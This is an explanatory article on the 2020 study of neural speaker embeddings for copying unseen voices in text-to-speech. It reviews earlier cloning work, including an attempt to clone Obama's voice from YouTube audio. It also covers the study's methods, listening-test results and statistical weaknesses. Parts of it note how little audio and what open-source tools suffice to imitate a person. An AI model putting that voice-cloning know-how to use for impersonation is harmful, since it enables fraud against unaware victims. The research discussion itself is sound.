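# Copying unseen voices with neural speaker embeddings: the 2020 study by Erica Cooper, Junichi Yamagishi and colleagues

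## Voice copying before the 2020 study

Cooper, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-to-Speech*, asked whether the newest methods for recognising people by their voices could help text-to-speech (TTS) software copy unseen speakers, people whose recordings were not used to train it. The best of those methods helped a little, and the speech sounded fairly natural. But the system copied unseen speakers much less closely than speakers it had been trained on.

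The seven authors, most of whom worked at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, posted the paper in October 2019 and presented it at the speech conference ICASSP in 2020. One of them, Junichi Yamagishi, had by then worked on copying voices for well over a decade.

### How the software works and how listeners grade it

*Voice Cloning*, a survey by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), divides a text-to-speech system into three parts. Text analysis converts spelling into something closer to pronunciation, often a string of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. An acoustic model then predicts how those sounds should come out in a particular voice, with its rhythm, stress and timbre. In the systems described here, it predicts a mel spectrogram, which shows how sound energy is spread across frequencies over time, on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram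 into audible sound. The vocoder in several of the studies below was WaveNet, a neural network that generates a sound wave one sample at a time.

A model that can speak in many voices needs an input that specifies which one to use. A speaker embedding serves this purpose. It is a fixed-length list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a neural network computes from speech to represent the speaker's voice. Much of the work on speaker embeddings comes from speaker verification, the automatic checking of whether two recordings come from the same person. A verification system compares the embeddings of the two recordings and accepts the match if their similarity is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of impostors accepted but increases the number of genuine speakers rejected. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are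 equally common, and a lower EER is better.

Human listeners are the final judges of a copied voice. They rate how natural a clip sounds from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score (MOS) for naturalness. They also compare the synthetic clip with a real recording of the target and rate how similar the two speakers are, from 1 to 4 in some papers and from 1 to 5 in others.

These scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the clips are, so a system's score depends on the other systems in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this known tendency in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* by running a series of listening tests, progressively restricting them to the better systems. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices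 for evaluation of synthesized speech*, therefore warn that MOS values from different papers or listening tests are not meaningfully comparable. The relevant figure in each study below is the gap between that study's scores for the copies and for the real recordings.

### Yamagishi and the average voice

Yamagishi received his doctorate from the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2006. His thesis pioneered speaker-adaptive speech synthesis, according to his biography at the National Institute of Informatics. Before this approach, a new synthetic voice required many hours of carefully annotated recordings from one person. Speaker adaptation starts from an "average voice", a statistical model of many people's speech, and shifts its parameters towards the new speaker. Yamagishi, Veaux and colleagues reported in 2012 that this required as little as five to seven minutes of speech, in *Speech synthesis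 technologies for individuals with vocal disabilities*.

Their intended users were people losing their voices. About three quarters of patients with motor neurone disease cannot speak by the time they die, and the communication aids then on sale offered a handful of voices, sometimes of the wrong sex and almost always with an American accent. One patient in Edinburgh had had the disease for three years when the team recorded him for five minutes in an informal interview. Plain adaptation would have copied the symptoms in his speech along with his vocal identity, so the team replaced parts of his voice model with parts from a model of his brother's voice. His family responded very positively.

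Accents were an early difficulty. In a 2014 interview published by the National Institute of Informatics, Yamagishi described a Scottish patient whose local accent was so thick that the general average voice was unsuitable. Twenty people who lived nearby recorded their speech, and an average of their voices came comfortably close to the patient's.

Yamagishi also co-created VCTK, a public set of recordings whose full name includes "Voice Cloning Toolkit". Its DataCite record lists 109 native speakers of English with various accents. Each read about 400 sentences, mostly from the Glasgow newspaper The Herald, plus a paragraph chosen to bring out the speaker's accent. The University of Edinburgh says the set was made for speech synthesis that adapts average voices to new speakers. Every neural-network study described below used its recordings.

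### Two ways to copy a new voice

When neural networks replaced the older statistical models, researchers could still either change the model to fit a new speaker or leave it unchanged and give it a description of the speaker.

The first option, fine-tuning, trains a working multi-speaker TTS model a little further on the new person's recordings. The recordings need transcripts because, at each step, the training program compares the model's version of a sentence with the person's recording of it, then adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. The second option, an external embedding, needs neither transcripts nor retraining. In this approach, called zero-shot voice cloning, a separate network computes an embedding from the new person's audio, and the TTS model speaks in the voice that the embedding describes.

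In *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018), Arık, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared fine-tuning with an encoder of this general kind. They trained a TTS model on audiobook recordings of 2,484 speakers and used it to clone the voices in VCTK. Fine-tuning the whole model took between half a minute and five minutes per voice and required storing about 25 million parameters for each person. The encoder took a few seconds and required storing 512 numbers.

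Fine-tuning copied a voice more closely than the encoder did when there were enough recordings of the target. With ten clips, listeners scored fine-tuning 3.16 for similarity on a scale from 1 to 4, and the encoder 2.85. With one clip, the scores were 2.59 and 2.48, about equal given the margins of error. Pairs of real recordings scored 3.91 when they came from the same person and 1.52 when they came from different people.

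Baidu's encoder could learn only from the TTS model's own training speakers, because it was trained to reproduce the embeddings that the TTS model had learned for them. When the team trained the whole system on just 84 VCTK speakers, the encoder generalised poorly to new voices. Cooper and colleagues similarly point out that an encoder trained jointly with a TTS model cannot benefit from anything outside the TTS training data, which has to be fairly clean. A network trained separately for speaker verification can use noisy, untranscribed speech from thousands of people.

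### The attempt on Obama's voice

Yamagishi's group had meanwhile tried copying voices more as a thief would. *Can we steal your vocal identity from the Internet?* (Lorenzo-Trueba, Fang and colleagues, 2018) started from a problem in research on detecting fake speech, a field in which Yamagishi also worked. Detectors had reached error rates near zero on the standard collection of fakes, but the makers of those fakes had used studio recordings. A real attacker would more likely use recordings of the victim found online, where almost anybody's voice is available.

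The team used Barack Obama as its test case and gathered 3 hours 7 minutes of his speech, mainly from YouTube videos with transcripts. The recordings ranged from very noisy and echoing to tolerable, and none were studio quality.

So the team first cleaned the recordings with a generative adversarial network, in which one network cleans noisy speech and another classifies clips as cleaned or originally clean. The first network improves by causing the second to make mistakes. The team trained the system on VCTK speech from 28 people, paired with damaged copies, some with added noise or echo and some re-recorded in an office through cheap devices. A version trained on every kind of damage raised listeners' ratings of cleanliness from 2.42 to 3.40 out of 5 but slightly lowered their ratings of quality, from 3.58 to 3.41. A version trained on noise alone removed far more noise, as measured by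 the instrument, but its quality rating fell to 2.73.

The team used the cleaned recordings to produce fakes with TTS and with voice conversion, which alters a recording of one person (here a bilingual woman) so that it sounds like another. The last step in both methods was a WaveNet vocoder trained on the cleaned Obama speech.

Neither text-to-speech (TTS) nor voice conversion copied Obama's voice successfully. Listeners scored the three TTS variants between 1.40 and 1.45 out of 5 for similarity to him, and the three conversion variants about 1.56. The 103 listeners were native speakers of Japanese, but they gave real recordings of Obama 4.70, so the language barrier is a poor explanation for the low scores.

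As a control, the team passed mel spectrograms of real Obama speech through the vocoder alone, which roughly simulates a perfect acoustic model. Similarity was 2.99, so the vocoder by itself had lowered the score by about 1.7 points. The acoustic model or the converter caused the rest of the drop.

Existing detectors caught the fakes easily, with an equal error rate of at most 2.32 percent. A detector trained on the stronger of two sets of older fakes separated all three TTS variants from real speech without error. Cleaning up the recordings had left audible traces, which made detection easier. Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues concluded that synthesis from noisy public recordings was "starting to become possible", which seems optimistic given these scores.

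### Google's three networks

In the same year, researchers at Google got much better results with about five seconds of audio per voice, though their recordings were far easier to work with than YouTube audio. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built their system from three separately trained networks.

The first network, the speaker encoder, reduces a recording to a list of 256 numbers called a speaker embedding. The team trained it for speaker verification, in which clips of the same person should give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction and clips of different people should give embeddings that lie far apart. They used 36 million untranscribed utterances from 18,000 people in the United States, taken from a private collection of voice searches. The second network, based on Google's earlier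 TTS model Tacotron 2, predicts a mel spectrogram from phonemes and the speaker embedding. The encoder stays frozen while this network trains. The third, a WaveNet vocoder, receives no information about the speaker except the spectrogram. Because the networks are trained separately, only the second needs transcripts, and the encoder can learn from recordings too poor for speech synthesis.

The team trained the second and third networks on 98 VCTK speakers and held out 11. Listeners rated similarity on a scale from 1 to 5, giving copies of seen speakers 4.22 and copies of unseen speakers 3.28. Real recordings of the same person scored 4.67, and real recordings of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25. Copies of seen speakers were about 80 percent of the way from the lower of those two scores to the higher, and copies of unseen speakers were a little over 40 percent of the way. Copies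 of unseen speakers sounded just as natural as those of seen speakers, scoring 4.20 for naturalness against 4.07.

A longer reference recording did little to close the gap. Similarity for unseen speakers rose from 2.85 with one second of audio to 3.17 with two and 3.31 with three, then levelled off, at 3.28 with five seconds and 3.18 with ten. Jia and colleagues attributed this to the small capacity of the embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and thought that using more audio would require fine-tuning. Someone misusing this system would therefore have needed only two or three seconds of a victim's speech to get nearly the closest copy it could make, and longer recordings would not have helped.

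Training the encoder on more speakers made the clones considerably closer to the original voices. The team retrained the encoder on public collections of different sizes and tested the clones on unseen speakers from LibriSpeech, a public set of audiobook readings. The equal error rate (EER) is how often a separate verification system made mistakes matching clones to the right people, so a lower EER means a closer copy.

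| Speakers used to train the encoder | Similarity (1 to 5) | EER |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (public) | 2.27 | 15.32% |
| 2,400 (public) | 2.43 | 11.95% |
| 8,400 (public) | 2.54 | 10.14% |
| 18,000 (private) | 3.03 | 5.08% |

The largest jump comes with the switch to Google's private data, which also contained many times more recordings. The table doesn't show how much of that jump is due to more speakers and how much to more speech per speaker.

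The variety of speakers in the TTS model's training data also mattered. The model trained on 98 VCTK speakers scored only 1.82 for similarity when copying LibriSpeech voices, while a model trained on about 1,200 LibriSpeech speakers scored 2.77 on VCTK voices. Even when the encoder describes a new voice accurately, a TTS model trained on too few voices can fail to reproduce it.

Jia and colleagues acknowledged that others could use such a system to impersonate people without consent, and they tested whether clones could be mistaken for the real speakers. They enrolled ten real LibriSpeech speakers and their clones in a verification system as twenty different people, and the system told them apart with an equal error rate of 2.86 percent. A clone was nearly always closer to other clones of the same person than to that person's real speech. The team concluded that its clones resembled their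 targets, but not closely enough to be confused with them.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the verification system had samples of the fakes on file, which a bank or a relative on the telephone would not have. When the team enrolled only real voices, as in the table above, the system usually matched the best clones to the people they imitated.

The clones had the right sex, pitch and broad resonances, but often the wrong accent, because the encoder had trained only on North American speech and most VCTK speakers are British. Some raters marked clones down for this. The clones also lost the speaker's characteristic prosody, the way a person times and intones a sentence. Cooper and colleagues cite these failings as evidence of room for improvement with unseen speakers. Speaker-recognition researchers had since devised several new kinds of embedding, but as far as the team knew,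 nobody had compared many of them to see whether one would reproduce more of an unseen speaker's voice.

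## How the 2020 system was built

Cooper and colleagues wanted to know which speaker embedding best models unseen speakers, and whether the best embeddings for speaker verification are also the best for text-to-speech (TTS). A computer can measure verification accuracy on its own, but judging a cloned voice requires training a TTS model and recruiting listeners. If verification accuracy predicted how closely a cloned voice would match the original, anyone building a voice cloner could choose the embedding with the highest accuracy.

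The team trained eight neural networks to produce embeddings and tested each one on verification. It then trained a separate TTS model for each kind of embedding, keeping the rest of the design the same.

### From a recording to an embedding

A network of this kind has three parts. The encoder computes a list of features for each frame, a slice of the recording lasting a few hundredths of a second. The pooling layer condenses these lists into a single list that has the same length for every recording. The classifier then predicts which of the training speakers is talking. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the classifier's errors, and the predictions have no other use. The embedding comes from a layer between the pooling and the final prediction.

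The standard embedding at the time was the x-vector, which Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018) introduced in *X-Vectors*. Its encoder combines each frame with its neighbours over a span of up to 15 frames and outputs 1,500 features per frame. A pooling layer then computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the whole recording. Another layer reduces these 3,000 numbers to 512, which form the x-vector.

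A mean over the whole recording mixes different sounds, such as vowels and hisses. Learnable dictionary encoding (LDE) sorts the frames into clusters and summarises each cluster separately. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Novel Learnable Dictionary Encoding Layer for End-to-End Language Identification* to recognise which language a person is speaking. The dictionary idea comes from older statistical systems, which compared speech with a set of typical sounds built in a separate step. In LDE, the cluster centres are learned with the rest of the network. Nobody labels the clusters, so they need not match any sounds a phonetician would recognise.

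In the version that Cooper and colleagues used, x_t is the list of features for frame t and e_c is the centre of cluster c. The layer first computes the squared distance from every frame to every centre:

r_tc = ‖x_t − e_c‖²

It converts the distances into weights, which add up to 1 for each frame:

w_tc = exp(−r_tc) / Σ_i exp(−r_ti)

A frame close to one centre belongs almost wholly to that cluster, and a frame midway between two centres counts half towards each. Finally, the layer computes how far the frames in each cluster lie from its centre on average:

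m_c = Σ_t w_tc (x_t − e_c) / Σ_t w_tc

Some of the team's networks also computed a standard deviation for each cluster. All of them had 32 clusters.

Suppose, for example, that each frame is a single number, a recording has frames 0, 1 and 4, and there are two clusters centred on 0 and 4. Frame 1 has a squared distance of 1 from the lower centre and 9 from the upper, so its weight for the lower cluster is about 0.9997. Frames 0 and 4 each sit on a centre and belong almost entirely to that cluster. The lower cluster's mean is about 0.50, the average of 0 and 1. The upper cluster contains little besides frame 4, so its mean distance from the centre is about 0.00. A plain average of all three frames is 1.67, which doesn't show that there are two groups.

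An x-vector also contains the standard deviation, here 1.70, which measures how far the frames spread but not the shape of their distribution. A mirror-image recording with frames at −0.67, 2.33 and 3.33 has the same mean and standard deviation, so x-vector pooling would give the same result for both recordings. LDE would give −0.48 and −1.15 for the mirror image, compared with 0.50 and 0.00 for the original. The difference between the methods is probably smaller in practice, because an x-vector encoder can learn features that lose little information when averaged.

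### A stricter training target

The team also varied the classifier's training objective. The usual objective, softmax, rewards the network for giving the right speaker the highest probability. That suits a system that only has to identify people from a fixed list. Verification and voice cloning involve people outside that list, so it helps if the embeddings of different speakers are far apart.

Angular softmax, which Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) devised for face recognition in *SphereFace*, builds in that separation. The classifier stores one vector for each training speaker. Let θ₁ be the angle between an embedding and its own speaker's vector, and θ₂ the angle between the embedding and another speaker's vector. If the stored vectors all have the same length, ordinary softmax classifies the embedding correctly when cos(θ₁) > cos(θ₂), meaning that θ₁ is the smaller angle. Angular softmax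 requires cos(mθ₁) > cos(θ₂), where m is a whole number of at least 2, so θ₁ must be less than θ₂/m (*Angular Softmax Loss for End-to-end Speaker Verification*, 2018).

If two speakers' directions are 60 degrees apart, an embedding between them might be 25 degrees from its own speaker and 35 from the other. Under ordinary softmax, that is correct. With m = 3, the angle to its own speaker is multiplied by three, and the resulting 75 degrees is more than 35, so the embedding fails. It has to move to within 15 degrees of its own speaker. The same rule applies to the other speaker's embeddings, which leaves a gap of 30 degrees between the two speakers. In general, the gap is (m − 1)/(m + 1) of the angle between them.

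A larger m gives a wider gap in theory but also makes the network harder to train. In one short-clip test from *Angular Softmax Loss for End-to-end Speaker Verification*, the equal error rate (EER) was 1.67 percent with ordinary softmax, 0.94 with m = 2, 0.67 with m = 3 and 0.70 with m = 4.

Cai, Chen and Li (2018) had already tested LDE and angular softmax, separately and together, in *Exploring the Encoding Layer and Loss Function*. They trained their networks on VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrity speech. When they compared embeddings by angle alone, the EER was 5.48 percent with plain averaging and ordinary softmax, 5.21 with LDE alone, 5.27 with angular softmax alone, and 4.56 with both. They also scored the pairs with PLDA, a statistical model trained to judge whether two embeddings belong to one person. With PLDA, angular softmax reached 4.46 percent with plain averaging and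 4.48 with LDE, so LDE no longer had an advantage. Cooper and colleagues used PLDA too, so they had reason to expect only a small gain from LDE.

### Public recordings of celebrities

All eight networks learned from the two parts of VoxCeleb. *VoxCeleb* (2017) presented the first, with 1,251 people, and Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018) added 6,112 more in *VoxCeleb2*. For the second part, a program searched YouTube for each celebrity's name plus the word "interview" and downloaded the top 100 videos. Face recognition picked out the stretches that showed the right person, and another network checked that the mouth movements matched the sound. The clips include recordings from red carpets, stadiums and quiet studios, as well as hand-held footage, and many contain laughter, music or other people talking.

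Cooper and colleagues trained on 7,325 of these speakers and about 1.28 million utterances. They added a million copies altered with echo, noise, music or background chatter, so that the networks would learn to ignore such sounds. Snyder and colleagues had found that this cut the EER for x-vectors from 9.40 to 6.00 percent on one test of speech from online videos.

Google had trained its best encoder on about 28 times as many utterances, but those recordings were private, while anyone could download VoxCeleb. VoxCeleb also had a wider range of accents than Google's recordings. Chung and colleagues counted 145 nationalities among the speakers in its second part, and only 29 percent of those speakers were American.

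### The verification results

The team tested the embeddings on 40 VoxCeleb celebrities kept out of training. The table gives the EER for each embedding before and after post-processing, which centres the embeddings and reduces them to the 200 numbers that best separate speakers. The team included the i-vector, an older statistical embedding, for comparison.

| Embedding | Numbers | Pooling | Training target | EER, raw | EER, post-processed |
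|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector | 400 | – | – | – | 5.33% |
| x-vector | 512 | mean and deviation | softmax | 3.30% | 3.21% |
| LDE-1 | 512 | cluster means | softmax | 3.42% | 3.45% |
| LDE-2 | 512 | cluster means | angular, m = 2 | 3.67% | 3.66% |
| LDE-3 | 512 | cluster means | angular, m = 3 | 3.03% | 3.17% |
| LDE-4 | 512 | cluster means | angular, m = 4 | 3.11% | 3.27% |
| LDE-5 | 256 | cluster means | angular, m = 2 | 3.29% | 3.37% |
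| LDE-6 | 200 | cluster means | angular, m = 2 | 3.27% | 3.27% |
| LDE-7 | 512 | cluster means and deviations | angular, m = 2 | 3.09% | 3.17% |

LDE-3 had the lowest error rate, at 3.03 percent, followed by LDE-7 at 3.09 percent. The post-processed x-vector had 3.21 percent. The differences are small. Of the test's 18,860 pairs of clips from the same person, the x-vector system wrongly rejected about 606 and LDE-3 about 572.

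The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The LDE networks had a different, deeper encoder than the x-vector network, ResNet34, and slightly different input features. With ordinary softmax, the newer encoder and LDE together did slightly worse than the x-vector. Angular softmax with m = 2 made the result worse still, unless the network had a smaller embedding or included the clusters' standard deviations. Without either change, angular softmax helped only with m = 3 or 4. As far as the paper indicates, the team trained each version once, so some of this pattern may be due to chance.

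Speaker verification has since become much more accurate. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, reached an error rate of 0.12 percent on the same benchmark, about one twenty-fifth of LDE-3's. They started from a network of roughly 600 million parameters that had already been trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech.

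### The text-to-speech model

The acoustic model was an extended version of Tacotron, the predecessor of the model Google had used. A program first converted the text into phonemes, and the model's encoder turned these into lists of numbers. A decoder then built the mel spectrogram step by step. At each step, an attention mechanism determined which phonemes the decoder should render.

The extension was self-attention, which relates each phoneme directly to all the others, so the start of a sentence can affect how the end sounds. The model kept the original encoder output alongside the self-attention output and used a separate attention mechanism for each. The vocoder was again WaveNet.

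To describe a speaker, the team computed an embedding for each of the person's recordings and averaged them. A layer in the TTS model then reduced the average from 512 numbers to 64. Cooper, Lai and colleagues explain in *multi-speaker-tacotron*, the page accompanying their code, that this helped reduce overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on new ones. With 512 numbers for each of only 99 training speakers, the model could easily have memorised the speakers individually.

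Those 99 speakers came from VCTK. The team left out two of the 109 for missing or inadequate data and held back eight as unseen speakers, four for development and four for the final test. To save time, the team started from a model already trained on a single voice, known as "Nancy". One more day of training on VCTK then produced speech about as good as four days of training from scratch. The Nancy recordings also contain more than three times as many different words as VCTK.

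### Where to insert the embedding

Nobody knew the best place to feed a speaker embedding into such a model, so the team tried three: the prenet, a small network at the entrance to the decoder; the encoder's output, just before the attention mechanisms; and the postnet, which refines the finished spectrogram. Using the postnet alone gave poor speech, so the team tested it only in combination with the others. The team also compared one model for all speakers with separate models for men and women.

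For this preliminary test, the team used x-vectors instead of human listeners. They generated speech in the voices of four seen and four unseen speakers, then compared the x-vector of each speaker's synthetic speech with that of their real speech. They measured similarity with cosine similarity, A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖), which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

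| Where the embedding went in | One model: seen | One model: unseen | Separate models: seen | Separate models: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenet | 0.357 | 0.402 | 0.438 | 0.361 |
| Attention | 0.709 | 0.490 | 0.711 | 0.476 |
| Prenet and attention | 0.676 | 0.489 | 0.708 | 0.533 |
| All three | 0.684 | 0.480 | 0.717 | 0.477 |

The team chose separate models for men and women and inserted the speaker embedding at both the prenet and the attention mechanisms. This setup gave the highest similarity for unseen speakers, 0.533, compared with 0.708 for seen speakers.

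The results in the table strongly support including the attention mechanisms, but only weakly support the other choices. The six settings that included the attention mechanisms scored between 0.476 and 0.533 for unseen speakers, and four voices are too few to separate such close results. Training separate models for men and women improved the results for unseen speakers in only one of the four rows. It also meant that each model was trained on only some of the 99 speakers, a drawback when the aim is to cover new voices. Because x-vectors were used both as the input and to measure the results, the best setting for them may not have been the best for LDE. The team used that setting for all 15 of its final TTS models: one for the post-processed x-vector and two for each of the seven LDE embeddings, raw and post-processed.

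### How much speech each copy used

For each unseen speaker, Cooper and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 50 studio recordings, without using their transcripts. They do not report the total duration, but Jia and colleagues measured the median VCTK recording at 3.3 seconds, or 1.8 seconds after trimming the silence at either end. Fifty recordings would therefore last very roughly one and a half to three minutes, probably nearer the lower end because Cooper and colleagues also trimmed the silence.

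Fifty recordings contain far more speech than the three seconds or so at which Google's system had stopped improving, so the 2020 system may have needed many fewer. The team did not test fewer recordings, or noisy recordings of the people whose voices it copied, although the embedding networks had trained on plenty of noisy speech.

The team published audio samples, the prepared VCTK data, trained Tacotron and WaveNet models, and code under a permissive open-source licence. They could not share the Nancy model for licensing reasons, but they included a script for training on VCTK alone. The software for computing embeddings from new recordings is a separate project by Cheng-I Lai, the study's second author. It dates from November 2019 and is also open source, according to Ecosyste.ms' entry for *pytorch-kaldi-neural-speaker-embeddings*. In June 2021 the team added scripts for generating new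 sentences with the trained models. A person with some programming skill could then compute an embedding for a new voice and use the models to generate speech in it, without training anything.

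## What listeners heard, and the team's two follow-ups

Cooper and colleagues compared all 15 models in one online listening test with 463 participants. Each model generated 50 sentences in each of twelve voices: four seen speakers, the four development speakers and the four test speakers. The team had already used the development speakers to choose the model's settings, so only the test speakers were completely new.

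Participants heard one clip at a time and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. They then compared it with a real recording of the target speaker and rated the similarity from 1 (definitely a different speaker) to 4 (definitely the same speaker). Each set of 25 clips included every system, and five people rated each set. Each model's score for a group of four speakers is the average of about 1,000 ratings.

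The test also included real recordings and, as in the Obama study, vocoded recordings. These were real speech passed through the vocoder alone, as a stand-in for a perfect acoustic model.

| Speech | Naturalness: seen | Naturalness: development | Naturalness: test | Similarity: seen | Similarity: development | Similarity: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 3.83 overall | – | – | 3.25 overall | – | – |
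| Vocoded recordings | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.55 | 3.02 | 2.79 | 2.82 |
| x-vector model | 3.20 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 2.93 | 1.86 | 2.37 |
| LDE-3 model | 3.09 | 3.24 | 3.48 | 2.89 | 1.88 | 2.46 |

### Seen and unseen voices

Real recordings of the target speaker scored only 3.25 out of 4 for similarity, so participants were often unsure whether two genuine clips came from the same person. Copies of seen speakers scored between 2.83 and 2.94 with every embedding. Vocoded speech scored 3.02, so the acoustic model had little room to improve on voices from its training data.

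Copies of unseen speakers scored much lower. LDE-3 scored 2.46 on the test speakers, about the midpoint of the scale, and 1.88 on the development speakers, which is nearer to "different speaker". The vocoder may explain part of the drop, since it had also trained only on the seen speakers, and vocoded speech scored about 0.2 points lower for unseen voices than for seen ones. The team attributed the rest to overfitting.

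A score of 1.88 is hard to judge because the test has no score for a stranger's voice to compare it with. Unlike those in the Google study by Jia and colleagues, participants never compared the voices of two different people.

### Did the better embedding help?

The paper's main claim is that the newer embeddings improve both similarity and naturalness for unseen speakers. On the test speakers, LDE-3 had the highest scores of all 15 models. It beat the x-vector by 0.29 points for naturalness and by 0.09 for similarity.

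The team tested both differences with the Mann–Whitney U test, which is used to check whether one system's ratings tend to rank above another's. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equal, was 5.9 × 10⁻¹¹ for naturalness and 0.02 for similarity.

The naturalness gain on these four voices is therefore clear. The similarity gain is much less certain, because LDE-3 was the best of 14 LDE variants. Even if none of the 14 truly differed from the x-vector, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 14 comparisons the threshold is about 0.004, and the similarity gain does not meet it.

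The team reported no correction for multiple comparisons in 2020, although Cooper and Yamagishi did use Bonferroni in their 2023 study of rating bias. Opinions differ on how much this matters. In their 2025 guidance for reviewers, Cooper and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real differences. They also accept a single test across all systems, followed by individual comparisons, as an alternative. The 2020 paper doesn't report such a test either.

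LDE-3's advantage over the x-vector nearly disappeared on the four development speakers, who serve as a second check. It scored 1.88 for similarity against the x-vector's 1.86, and 3.24 for naturalness against 3.19. Twelve of the 15 models copied these four people more closely than LDE-3 did. On seen speakers, LDE-3 sounded slightly less natural than the x-vector. With only four voices, even a thousand ratings provide little evidence about which system would sound better on others.

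The evidence for LDE as a group is somewhat stronger than the evidence for LDE-3 in particular. On the development speakers, 13 of the 14 LDE variants scored higher than the x-vector for similarity and one tied with it, and the average gain was about 0.12 points. On the test speakers, the average gain was only 0.02 points, and four variants scored lower than the x-vector.

The choice of embedding mattered less than whose voice the model was copying. LDE-3's similarity scores for the two groups of unseen speakers, 2.46 and 1.88, differ by 0.58 points, while the best and worst of the 15 models differ by only 0.18 on the test speakers. Models that did well on one group did not tend to do well on the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.05, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

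### Verification accuracy as a guide

LDE-3 had both the lowest equal error rate (EER) and the highest scores on the test speakers. In *Encoder Factorization for Capturing Dialect and Articulation Level in End-to-End Speech Synthesis*, her final report on the grant that supported the work, Cooper (2021) stressed this as a sign that these embeddings suit several tasks. But with 15 models, the same one would come first on both measures by chance one time in 15.

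The pattern does not hold below first place. LDE-7 had the second-lowest EER, yet its copies of the test speakers scored lowest for both similarity (2.28) and naturalness (3.18). The post-processed version of LDE-1 had one of the highest EERs but came within 0.02 points of LDE-3 on both scores. Across all 15 models, the correlation between EER and similarity is almost exactly zero on the test speakers. On the development speakers it is about 0.5, meaning that less accurate embeddings tended to give closer copies. Cooper and colleagues wrote that they found no "meaningful correlations" between verification and TTS scores.

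The 15 embeddings had EERs between 3.03 and 3.67 percent, a narrow range in which to look for an effect. The 2020 result therefore shows only that EER doesn't help in choosing between embeddings that are already about equally accurate. The quality of an embedding can still matter, since Google's clones got closer to their targets when the encoder learned from many more speakers.

Later work points the same way. In a retest reported in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025) found that a strong verification embedding gave less similar copies than the TTS system's original encoder. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for a reason in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*. They trained embedding networks under 35 different conditions and used each one to score how alike pairs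 of different people sounded in real recordings that listeners had already rated. How closely a network's scores matched the listeners' ratings had almost no relation to its EER (a correlation of 0.07).

How closely a network's similarity scores matched listeners' ratings depended on how it was trained. The match was weakest for networks trained to classify speakers with a margin between them, a method closely related to the angular softmax behind LDE-3. Networks trained by comparing recordings with one another matched the ratings much better, often at a similar EER. Chen and colleagues linked this to the number of independent directions over which a network spreads its speakers. People seem to judge voices on only a few dimensions, while a verification network can use any difference between speakers, including those people wouldn't notice. When the team cut one kind of embedding from 192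 numbers to 3, its correlation with listeners' ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but its EER also rose, from 1.6 to 20.5 percent.

Chen and colleagues studied using embeddings to assess real voices, not to clone them. Their result still makes the 2020 finding less surprising, because an embedding can get better at verification by encoding details that listeners don't hear.

### More speakers in the training data

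If the TTS model was overfitting to about 100 voices, training it on more voices might help. Cooper, Lai and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Can Speaker Augmentation Improve Multi-Speaker End-to-End TTS?*, presented at the Interspeech conference. Clean recordings of many more speakers were hard to find, so the team tried two substitutes.

One follow-up was to create artificial speakers. The team played every VCTK recording at 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal speed, which changes the pitch and resonances as well as the pace, and labelled the results as new speakers. This tripled the number of voices. Researchers had already used this method to improve speaker verification.

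The other was to add 200 real speakers from four collections made for purposes other than TTS. In one collection, every sentence had the form "place green at B 4 now", and another had loud line noise and echo. To stop the model from reproducing such flaws, the team gave its postnet a channel label identifying each recording's collection. When generating speech, they set the label to VCTK to get studio sound. They also trained a second LDE network to recognise English dialects and fed its embeddings to the TTS model's text encoder.

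Sixty native English speakers rated 20 systems, this time scoring similarity from 1 to 5. They also guessed each speaker's accent from six choices. The team tabulated true against guessed accents for each system and measured the distance between this table and the one for real speech. A distance of 0 would mean that listeners recognised and mistook the synthetic accents exactly as they did the real ones. The table below gives results for some of the models that took phonemes as input.

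| Training data and additions | Naturalness: seen | Naturalness: test | Similarity: seen | Similarity: development | Similarity: test | Accent distance: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | – |
| VCTK only (baseline) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.12 |
| Speed-altered speakers | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.20 |
| Four more collections | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
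| … with channel labels | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| … and dialect embedding 5 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| … and dialect embedding 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

The baseline was the best system from the earlier paper, and its scores show why results from different listening tests can't be compared directly. Its naturalness score for test speakers rose from 3.48 to 4.0 on the same five-point scale, but the score for real recordings also rose, from 3.83 to 4.5. Cooper and Yamagishi later found that a system's score could fall by as much as 1.28 points when listeners heard it only alongside better systems. The similarity tests used different scales, so the change from 2.46 to 2.7 doesn't show an improvement.

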